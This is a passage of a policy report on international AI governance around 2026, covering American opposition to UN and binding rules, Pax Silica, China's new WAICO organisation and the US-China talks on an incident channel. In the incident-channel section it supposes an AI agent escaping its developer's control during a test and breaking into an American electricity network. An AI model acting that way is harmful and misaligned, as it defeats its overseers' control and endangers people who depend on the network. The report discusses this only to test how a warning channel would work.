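*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) gives the fullest defence of the policy. Kratsios argued that governance should be local because it must serve particular people's needs. In his view, international bodies use safety, climate and equity as excuses for central management, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control". He cited nuclear power as a warning, saying that fear had held it back for decades. He added that rules built around speculative risks protect large incumbents and shut developing countries out of the AI economy.

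The objection to central control is the weakest of these, because no existing venue has such control, including the UN's new bodies. One could answer that international bodies tend to gain power over time, but Kratsios did not rely on that argument. He described the international efforts he opposed as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination", so he objected to both weak and strong bodies.

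His claim that global rules would protect incumbents is more interesting, because most of the incumbents are American. If he is right, a government acting only from national position should welcome the rules. Either U.S. officials sincerely worry about competition or, more likely, they expect the rules to slow the leading companies more than their competitors.

Officials also distrust the international bodies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration objected that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or cultural aims at odds with American values. It also complained that Chinese companies had used some of these efforts to influence technical standards for surveillance and facial recognition.

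The last reason is a disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Kratsios told the Security Council that "so-called existential risk" was an ideological fixation, on a par with social equity and "climate catastrophism". Earlier in the same meeting, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, now co-chair of the UN Panel, had told the Council that nobody yet knows how to build AI that reliably follows instructions. American domestic policy has since moved somewhat towards Bengio's view. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers can show the government their most capable models before release, so it can check them for cybersecurity and national security risks. The administration evidently thinks some models could be dangerous, but it objects to foreigners having a say in what is done about them.

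### What the country's position adds

A leading state loses from a universal treaty under the illustrative formula in the previous section, partly because it needs no technology from others. American officials made nearly the same argument. Vance said in Paris that the United States had "all components across the full AI stack", meaning everything from chip design to applications. In Delhi, Kratsios said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year, and that more than three quarters of the billion people using leading American AI platforms were outside the United States.

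Those foreign users change the outside option, which the formula set at zero. Without an agreement, American companies keep selling abroad, and their products spread American standards without a negotiation. CSIS made the same point about the administration's July 2025 order on AI exports, which aimed for worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models. If this freedom is worth 5 on the formula's invented scale and Washington expects any agreement to end it, even the direct deal with China, worth 3, would be worse than no deal.

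Chips give Washington another reason to avoid the UN. At the Security Council, China's vice foreign minister, who spoke just before Kratsios, attacked "high fences around a small yard", a phrase for American export controls, and asked governments to remove artificial barriers to technology. In Geneva the following July, Secretary-General António Guterres called for locked-in access to AI for developing countries. Both were asking for access to the technology that gives the United States most of its influence, and in the General Assembly the United States would have only one vote on such requests. When it sells to one country at a time, it sets terms with each, but a hundred buyers negotiating together could ask for guaranteed supply. Benvenisti and Downs thought powerful states try to prevent this kind of combination.

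This account predicts the refusal of a binding treaty well, but it predicts the refusal to sign in Paris less well, because signing there would not have burdened American developers.

### The record before 2025

In 2019 the United States endorsed the OECD's AI Principles and welcomed the G20's. It helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 and endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. In 2024 it led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI. Sierra Leone's foreign minister later recalled that the resolution had 120 co-sponsors and the support of all 193 members. In September 2024 the United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention.

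The change from Biden to Trump does not fully explain the break, because the first three steps date from Trump's first term. Kratsios was the government's chief technology officer when it joined the Global Partnership. The break also partly reflects changes in the technology by 2025. In 2020 no chatbot had a billion users and there was no $700 billion building programme, so little was at stake in agreeing to broad principles.

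The contrast in the record is also smaller than it looks. All but one of these texts were voluntary. The exception, the Council of Europe's convention, lets each party choose between applying its obligations directly to private developers and dealing with them through other suitable measures. Norway and the EU declared that they would apply the obligations, while Ukraine chose other measures. For a country whose frontier AI comes almost entirely from private companies, that choice removes most of the burden. No American administration, including Biden's, has proposed a binding treaty that would limit frontier developers.

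The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states, including the United States, and the EU as signatories in October 2026. The United States had neither ratified the convention nor renounced its signature. Only the EU had ratified, so the convention was not in force. The administration could have made a point by formally disowning the signature, as George W. Bush's did in 2002 with the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, but it loses nothing by leaving it in place.

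National position therefore explains why the United States never offered to bind its developers. The second Trump administration's beliefs better explain why the country stopped supporting harmless texts at the UN and in Paris. That refusal has been selective, since the administration signed up to the Delhi declaration and new G7 texts.

### What Washington uses instead

| Instrument | Who takes part | What it obliges them to do |
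|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | American frontier developers | Nothing; they may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release |
| Chip export controls | Companies that sell advanced chips containing American technology | Obtain a licence for restricted destinations or face penalties |
| American AI Exports Program | Foreign governments and companies that buy | Whatever each contract requires |
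| Pax Silica declaration | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Nothing legally binding |
| AI Opportunity statement | 35 countries, including the United States | Nothing legally binding |
| G7 texts from Évian | The seven members and the EU | Nothing legally binding |

The only binding public rules in the table are American law, and foreign governments had no vote on them.

At home, the administration prefers rules for particular uses and sectors over a general AI law. The June order creates a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre also has voluntary evaluation agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) noted that nobody had explained whether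 the two schemes would connect.

The United States has loosened export controls for partners, but the controls are still meant to hold against rivals. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a "diffusion framework" that sorted countries into tiers and capped chip sales to the middle tier, which included India. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models (the files that hold a trained model). The Trump administration repealed the framework. Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025) reported that Vance promised in Paris to keep American chip technology from adversaries.

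American officials offer countries attending UN meetings on the "AI divide" an alternative, the American AI Exports Program, which sells packages that run from data centres to applications. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes what the administration added to the program in Delhi. The Commerce Department will include partner countries' own AI companies in the packages. A branch of the Peace Corps will send volunteers with technical skills, a new fund at the World Bank will help with costs, and the government's standards agency will work on common standards for AI agents. Kratsios promised buyers that American companies would build the infrastructure and that "it's yours". He also denied wanting to impose global standards, which is hard to reconcile with an export order that aims to spread American standards.

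Pax Silica is the nearest thing to a new American venue. The State Department started it in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and energy for AI. ITIF (2026) lists seven launch signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counted the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, among the founding members, but the Dutch signed only in June 2026. Nine others, including Germany, Argentina, Kazakhstan and the EU, joined with them at the second summit, bringing the total to 24. One more had signed by August. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

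That summit also produced the AI Opportunity statement, a separate text with different signatories. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), countries that signed it committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The statement thus takes a position on AI rules, which makes it the kind of recruiting tool Drezner expected when great powers disagree. The supply-chain declaration commits its signatories to less. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) shows that the EU joined that text, which covers supply chains and AI security, while its AI Act remained law.

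Funding for Pax Silica is modest so far. In July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The work starts with a pilot at Panama's ports and customs to speed up shipments of chips and minerals by certifying where they come from. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues asked what the initiative had to offer without a public plan.

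The G7, an older club, met at Évian, France, in June 2026. President Macron's government invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch with the leaders, along with non-member governments such as Brazil and Kenya. The leaders adopted nine declarations. The one with the most on AI concerns children online. It calls for AI systems suited to a user's age, joint action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and a shared framework among advanced economies in place of separate national rules. Although the shared framework contrasts with American statements about local governance, it fits Helberg's distinction because the harm is specific and the group is small and friendly. Talks on frontier AI stayed on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Ministers had updated the reporting scheme for the G7's voluntary code in May, but the leaders did not mention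 it.

### Does refusal leave the field to China?

Critics say the administration is handing China the role of rule-maker. CSIS wrote of a "leadership vacuum" that Beijing appeared ready to fill. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) made a similar argument in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, published in May after a Chinese vice minister had promoted Beijing's approach at a UN meeting. China does not object to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), so it can easily present itself as the cooperative power. Axios (2025) raised the more practical concern that, after an AI disaster, the United States might be outside any agreement other countries had made for dealing with it.

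CSIS also noticed an inconsistency in the policy. The AI Action Plan aims to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, which would normally mean attending their meetings and competing over posts and wording. Kratsios instead tried to make those bodies matter less.

The administration does not think global AI governance is worth competing over. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau told the June summit that global AI governance at the UN and in China's new organisation was a "myth", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that "no state-directed rival can keep pace" with the American private sector and its partners. Helberg offered governments what he called "innovation sovereignty", in which a country contributes to new breakthroughs without trying to build every layer of the technology itself.

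Landau's argument about the UN is stronger for now. Even CSIS thought that an American boycott made the Global Dialogue less relevant, and if so, China gains less by leading it. The boycott is also incomplete, since Washington sent a White House adviser to speak in Geneva. American companies have been more visible. Microsoft and Meta spoke at the Dialogue's launch in New York in September 2025, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Anthropic joined a commission that the ITU set up in 2026.

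His confidence in American technology depends on other countries being able to get it. By the start of July 2026 the government had put a hold on the release of Fable 5, a frontier model from Anthropic, and Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories then wanted assurances about future access. Some companies were already turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or too expensive. This threatens the American strategy more than speeches in Geneva do, because a buyer who fears being cut off has reason to want a treaty that guarantees supply, or to buy from China.

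Staying away could hurt the United States more at the Global Dialogue's 2027 session, where governments have to agree on a text. American companies can attend the session but cannot negotiate the text.

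## Why does China back the UN and found its own organisation?

China promotes AI governance both at the UN and through its own organisation in Shanghai, while the United States rejects it in both places. Chinese officials have called the UN the main venue for international AI rules since 2023. In July 2026, China also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which sits outside the UN system. China's position largely explains why it does both. Its AI developers are second only to America's and it has many supporters in the General Assembly, but it has no seat in the G7 or the OECD.

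### From a declaration to an organisation

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It was a statement of principles, with no members or staff. SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, traces WAICO to two of those principles in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. One was respect for national sovereignty in how countries use AI. The other was to develop AI as a global public good under the UN, so that poorer countries could catch up.

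In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, drafted by China, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The United States supported it, as China had supported the American resolution that March. China followed with its own capacity-building plan and joined Zambia in promoting AI capacity building at UN headquarters.

China's regional partners adopted the same language. In September 2025 the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic bloc led by China and Russia, declared support for the UN's "core role" in AI decisions, according to GMT8 Press (2025). The declaration's opening, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, lists nine countries, all of which later joined WAICO. India, the bloc's tenth member, is not listed and did not join.

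Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the United States published its AI Action Plan. He released a thirteen-point plan for global AI governance with the proposal. Xi took the proposal to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), Xi hoped the organisation would supply public goods through cooperation on development strategies, "governance rules and technological standards".

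On 16 July 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. China ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. Russia's government accepted it twelve days later and instructed its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Казаков's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification.

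The organisation was still being set up that month. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in China's state-run Economic Daily (经济日报), presented China's ratification, the first by any member, as a way to speed up that work.

### What the agreement sets up

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai. According to SESEC, a Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit non-members as observers. Any state may join WAICO.

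The agreement gives WAICO three priorities: building AI capacity in developing countries through training, joint research and policy exchanges; matching countries that need AI systems with suppliers; and supporting the UN by helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body that coordinates communications among post-Soviet states, adds the more technical tasks of harmonising standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Vision IAS's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) Launched* (2026), written for candidates for India's civil service, says that the mandate covers only civilian AI. If so, WAICO, like the UN's new bodies, does not cover military AI.

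None of these functions would oblige a member to restrain its developers. Xi's "governance rules" of 2025 have narrowed to technical standards. Standards can still matter a great deal, because a ministry that has built its hospital records or customs checks around one supplier's formats will find it expensive to switch, even if no treaty requires those formats.

China's control over WAICO will depend on the organisation's voting rules and funding. SESEC's account covers neither, and it omits the number of ratifications needed for the agreement to take effect. According to SESEC, WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. If the Council works by consensus, China can block any decision, but so can any other member, including small ones such as Dominica. If it votes by majority, the other members could outvote China, though China would probably still get its way on most things if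 it provided most of the funding.

### Who joined and who stayed out

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (with Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
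| Caribbean and Latin America | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

That makes 37 states. By November the Chinese government was counting 38 founding members.

No member of the European Union, the G7 or the OECD joined WAICO. Oman joined, but the other five Gulf monarchies (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain) did not. India sent officials to the Shanghai conference but did not sign, making it the only one of the five original BRICS countries (with Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa) outside WAICO, according to India's World's *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*.

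SESEC repeats a Chinese institute's estimate that WAICO's members hold nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population estimate is somewhat high, as the 37 members have about 3.3 billion people, or roughly 40% of the total, and more than two fifths of those live in China. Any state can join, but only about one in five has so far, including 13 of Africa's 54 states and 5 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, regions WAICO is meant to serve. By comparison, 163 countries sent delegations to the UN's Global Dialogue ten days before the WAICO signing.

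Several WAICO members have also joined American or European projects. Kazakhstan signed the American Pax Silica declaration in June and the WAICO agreement in July, and its president then offered to host WAICO's Central Asian office. Georgia was among the first states to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention. For governments like these, joining WAICO is a way to gain a second supplier.

### A study of fifteen institutions

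A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to place the proposed body among existing ones. They coded fifteen AI texts and institutions on who may join, what each one emphasises and how much formal machinery it has. For emphasis they scored principles at 0, 0.5 or 1 and combined five of the scores:

**Orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)**

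Breadth of membership runs from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a body open to all. Formal machinery runs from 0 to 5, with one point each for a published charter, a secretariat, a separate budget, voting rules and a clear list of members.

| Text or institution | Entry rule | Orientation | Breadth | Machinery (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Initiative | Open to all | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
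| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Open to all | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Dialogue and Panel | Open to all | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Council of Europe convention | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues concluded that WAICO would fill a gap. Western bodies select members by shared values and focus on rights and safety. The UN is open, but its approach is grounded in human rights. BRICS and the African Union have texts that put development first, but these are regional or closed. Only China's 2023 Initiative combined open entry with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development, and it was a declaration with no organisation behind it.

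That part of the map is empty only if the dividing line is set above +1. The formula adds three terms and subtracts two, so a text that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1, not zero. UNESCO's recommendation has exactly that score and is open to all, so with a lower line it falls on the same side of the map as WAICO.

The study also left out the ITU, on the ground that it is a technical body and not a general maker of AI rules. That was reasonable in June, but it is harder to defend now that WAICO's tasks have turned out to be training, interoperability and technical standards, because the ITU does all three and has universal membership.

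The paper is a draft, and four of its five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They acknowledged that nobody had tested whether other coders would reach the same scores, and that fifteen cases are a small sample of more than a hundred bodies. They also had to compare a founding statement with finished legal texts, which are usually more specific. One score has been out of date since the signing. WAICO now has a charter, a secretariat and a list of members, at least on paper, so it would earn about 3 for machinery, level with the UN's new bodies.

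Unlike most writers on this subject, Guey and colleagues stated their predictions in advance. They predicted that the organisation's members would mostly be developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies. This was correct, with Russia as the obvious exception, although Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya had joined China in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration. They also predicted that members would face no test of values or political system, and the agreement's open entry rule confirms this. Their third prediction, that there would be little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, was also correct. Only three of the 37 members, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, belong to both, though Serbia hosted the Partnership's ministerial meeting in December 2024.

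These tests were easy to pass because press reports had already described the invited states' regions, and almost any account of WAICO, friendly or hostile, would have predicted a similar list. The list cannot show whether WAICO competes with Western clubs, complements the UN or, as Guey and colleagues thought most likely, serves as a "caucus with an address" where developing countries agree on positions to take elsewhere. Its members could first act as a caucus in May 2027, when the Global Dialogue meets in New York to finish its "common understandings".

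### Why China wants both

China gives up little by supporting the UN, because nothing now under discussion there would restrain Chinese AI developers, and China could veto any enforcement by the Security Council. In principle, a strong UN treaty on frontier AI would burden China almost as much as the United States, since Chinese developers would have to obey it too. Supporting the UN also brings China some benefits. Developing countries have a majority in the General Assembly and many of them share China's complaints about export controls, so an open meeting on AI is a good place for China to raise them. The American refusal to take part also makes China look more cooperative by comparison.

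But China does not run the UN. The General Assembly chooses the Dialogue's co-chairs, European delegations press for human rights language, and the United States can return at any time. In Shanghai, China is the host, by far the largest member and the government that receives other members' ratifications, and no Western state is present to object to the agenda. China sides with weaker states at the UN but acts in Shanghai as Benvenisti and Downs expected powerful states to act.

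China also has AI models to sell. Its companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so others can run them without paying the developer for each use. India's World reports that use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many models, more than doubled to 25 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in the last week of June 2026. That was 78% more than the use of American models. OpenRouter's users are probably more sensitive to price than most, so Chinese models' worldwide share is likely to be lower. Still, an organisation whose job includes matching buyers with suppliers would suit these companies well.

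China's domestic laws help explain why sovereignty comes first in so many of its texts. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could sway public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, and the law requires the output to reflect "core socialist values". Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content. Xi told the Shanghai conference in July that China would go on improving its laws and ethical guidelines to keep AI controllable, according to Caixin Global. A global treaty with a strong human rights chapter could call the content rules into question, while an organisation that promises to respect each member's sovereignty leaves those rules alone.

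Neither the UN nor WAICO deals with the most capable models, which only direct talks with Washington could limit effectively. China can therefore back both organisations without deciding what it would accept in those talks.

### A rival body or a development offer?

Morse and Keohane's account of rival institution-building partly fits China's case, because China has no place in the Western clubs and responded by founding a body whose entry rule is the opposite of theirs. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued that China wants to show global leadership as the United States withdraws and to win developing countries over to its "state-centric governance vision".

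The Chinese government describes WAICO as aid. Xi said it responds to the call of the Global South, according to Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the Shanghai conference he promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional blocs (including the African Union and the Arab League), and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

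China's offer is small compared with the need. Five thousand places over five years is 1,000 a year, or seven to eight for each of the 134 countries in the Group of 77. The package includes little computing power, which is what many of these governments lack most. In Shanghai, Cambodia's prime minister asked for broader access to advanced models and computing power. China is itself short of advanced chips, so it has few to give away.

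Xi announced these gifts as China's own and did not reserve them for WAICO's members. China could have provided all of them without a treaty, a Council or a headquarters, as it did with earlier training programmes. The organisation adds a standing group of governments that meets in Shanghai and works on common standards, which is valuable to China mainly for the influence it brings. Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, called the approach "selective shaping", in which China concentrates on standards, training and coalitions, where it is strong, and leaves the rest of AI governance alone.

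Critics are right that this creates dependence, but American offers do too. Chandola's colleague Sameer Patil warned that a Chinese or American supplier can cut off access overnight. American officials showed the risk in June, when they briefly restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Open-weight models are safer because a government that has downloaded one can keep running it. It would still depend on the supplier for new versions, and on a cloud provider if it had no data centre of its own.

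A member can get training from WAICO and still know that Beijing is building a coalition. These two accounts of WAICO differ only on China's motive, which is hard to observe from outside. Outsiders can observe whether WAICO's standards stay open to products from other countries, and whether members that buy American systems get the same help as those that buy Chinese ones. The organisation had not begun work by November, so neither could be observed yet.

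### Praising the UN from outside it

Critics can point out that China says the UN should lead, yet has set up a body outside the UN that will train officials and work on standards, which UN agencies already do. More than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network for building AI capacity before WAICO existed. The Economic Daily commentary criticised AI governance as badly fragmented, yet it welcomed the ratification of another organisation.

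In the same article, Beijing explains founding its own organisation by arguing that cooperation on governance cannot wait. The dates partly support this. The General Assembly took eleven months just to settle the terms of its Panel and Dialogue, while WAICO went from proposal to signed treaty in just under a year. But WAICO could move quickly partly because the governments most likely to object had stayed away.

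It is also normal for a country to found a body outside the UN. Germany did so with the renewable energy agency, and nobody took that as an attack on the UN. Guterres would probably not have attended the WAICO signing if he had seen the organisation as a threat, and he praised China's open-source models while in Shanghai. His attendance does not commit the General Assembly to anything, however. China has not tried to weaken the UN's new bodies, and it let the resolution that created them pass without a vote.

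The charge is stronger when applied to the substance of rules. China has not had to give up anything so far to support the UN, and its support will remain untested until the UN asks for something China would rather not give, such as inspection of its developers. A less demanding test may come first, as Guterres told the conference that the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development. China could pay into that fund and share control with other donors and recipient countries, or it could spend through WAICO.

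## What do the United States and China negotiate directly?

The United States and China discuss the most capable AI models in bilateral talks. Since 2024, these talks have produced a few short statements, a promise of further meetings and a plan for a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but no limits on what developers may build.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Xu and Yang (2024) reported in *Talks open window for cooperation* that both sides called the meeting constructive. But the two governments published separate summaries and left without a joint statement, a shared project or any new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate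 to reduce urgent AI risks*, attribute the stalled talks partly to who attended and want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts.

The one substantive result came that November in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the commitment in their accounts of the meeting. It is narrow, since either side can still use AI to detect a launch, pick targets or draft the options a president has minutes to consider. A commentary from Tsinghua University called a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and urged the two sides to find red lines they could both accept. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, rated the results of the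 talks as modest.

### The talks restart under Trump

The Trump administration held no official AI dialogue with China for more than a year and a half. Trump and Xi agreed to start one when they met in Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Semafor, which found sceptics and supporters of the talks in both American parties.

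Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York, just before Xi's state visit in September. China's Commerce Ministry said it took place within the two countries' trade consultations. Trade negotiators had taken over a subject that diplomats and security officials had handled in Geneva. The same teams bargain over tariffs and rare earths, so each side can exchange concessions on AI for concessions on other issues.

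In New York, the United States proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. When a reporter asked on 24 September whether China had agreed to an emergency hotline, a foreign ministry spokesman neither confirmed nor denied it and referred the question to other departments, according to Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026).

Two days later both governments announced the channel. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese statement each listed a continuing dialogue, a communication channel for incidents and another meeting in the autumn. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit overall, but said the two sides also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their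 militaries.

### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest account of the agenda in a New York speech on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. None of this would require a developer to run a test or delay a release.

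Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more than the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but it sets a weaker standard, because an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision without really controlling it. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), more than a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

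BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but did not list any. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

It is unclear whether the promised November round took place as a separate meeting. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted the White House's deadline as a reference to the Shenzhen summit. If that is right, the leaders' conversation there may have been the round. In Caixin on 24 November, the commentator Gilad Abiri still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. By early December, neither government had published results from a technical session.

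### Where the two accounts differ

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks, September | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI-related incidents" |
| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | China respects the American term but keeps "AI" in its own texts |
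| Work areas | Pre-release testing and human judgment, in Bessent's speech | None listed |
| Military decisions, Shenzhen | Humans always involved, in Bessent's interview | No mention |
| Human control, Shenzhen | Bessent spoke of military decisions | Xi said that AI in general must always remain under human control |

The difference in terms began with Trump, who dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake. His administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. When reporters asked about the change, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording and that all sides could keep looking for consensus. The difference could still cause trouble later, because many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems that far outperform humans. A Chinese or American official could therefore argue that an accident with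 an ordinary chatbot falls outside an "SI" channel.

The omission of military decisions matters more. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks but does not mention weapons or commanders. Such summaries leave out much of any conversation, so Xi may have said what Bessent reported. But both governments published the commitment in Lima, and only the American side did after Shenzhen. In a dispute over an AI-directed strike, American officials could therefore quote only their own treasury secretary.

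### How an incident channel would work

An incident channel lets one government quickly tell another that something has gone wrong, so that the other does not mistake an accident for an attack. It needs an agreed trigger, a sender, a receiver and a response.

| Step | What the governments have announced | What they have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "serious" incident; the United States proposed threats to national security | Which events count, and how soon a government must report them |
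| Sender | The government whose country's model is involved | How it learns of the incident from the company |
| Receiver | The other government | Which office answers, and whether it works around the clock |
| Response | Nothing | Whether the receiver must reply, share data or hold off retaliation |

Suppose a Chinese company loses control of an AI agent during a test, and the agent gets into an American electricity supplier's network. The company has to notice and tell Beijing, where an official has to decide that the incident is serious enough to warn the Americans. That official then has to reach someone in Washington who can alert the people defending the network. If any of them hesitates, the Americans see only an intrusion from China.

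Private companies build nearly all the models, so the weakest step in passing a warning between governments may be the first one, when a company informs its own government. The American scheme under which developers show Washington their models is voluntary. Bessent and He, who lead the dialogue, run economic policy, not cyber defence. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues more broadly that each side needs institutions that can define risk thresholds and speak with enough authority to sustain agreements.

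*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that press reports compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone." The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 let them send messages but did not require them to. A 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects on its missile warning systems. Each side therefore had to report what it detected as well as what it had done. Bessent has described only notices about a government's own models. On that description, an American agency that detected an AI attack from an unknown source could use the channel to tell China but would have no agreed duty to do so.

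EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Christopher LaRoche also looked to the Cold War contacts in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He warned that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Some of the most specific proposals for filling these gaps have come from China. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the November round first agree on what counts as a major risk. The two sides would then settle which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what should happen to a government that fails to report. A Chinese source close to the negotiations told the account that the September talks had been too rushed to settle such details. These proposals are not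 official policy, but Beijing rarely lets such outlets publish ideas it finds embarrassing.

Because even a perfect channel helps only after something has gone wrong, Abiri suggested that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

### What legal weight the texts have

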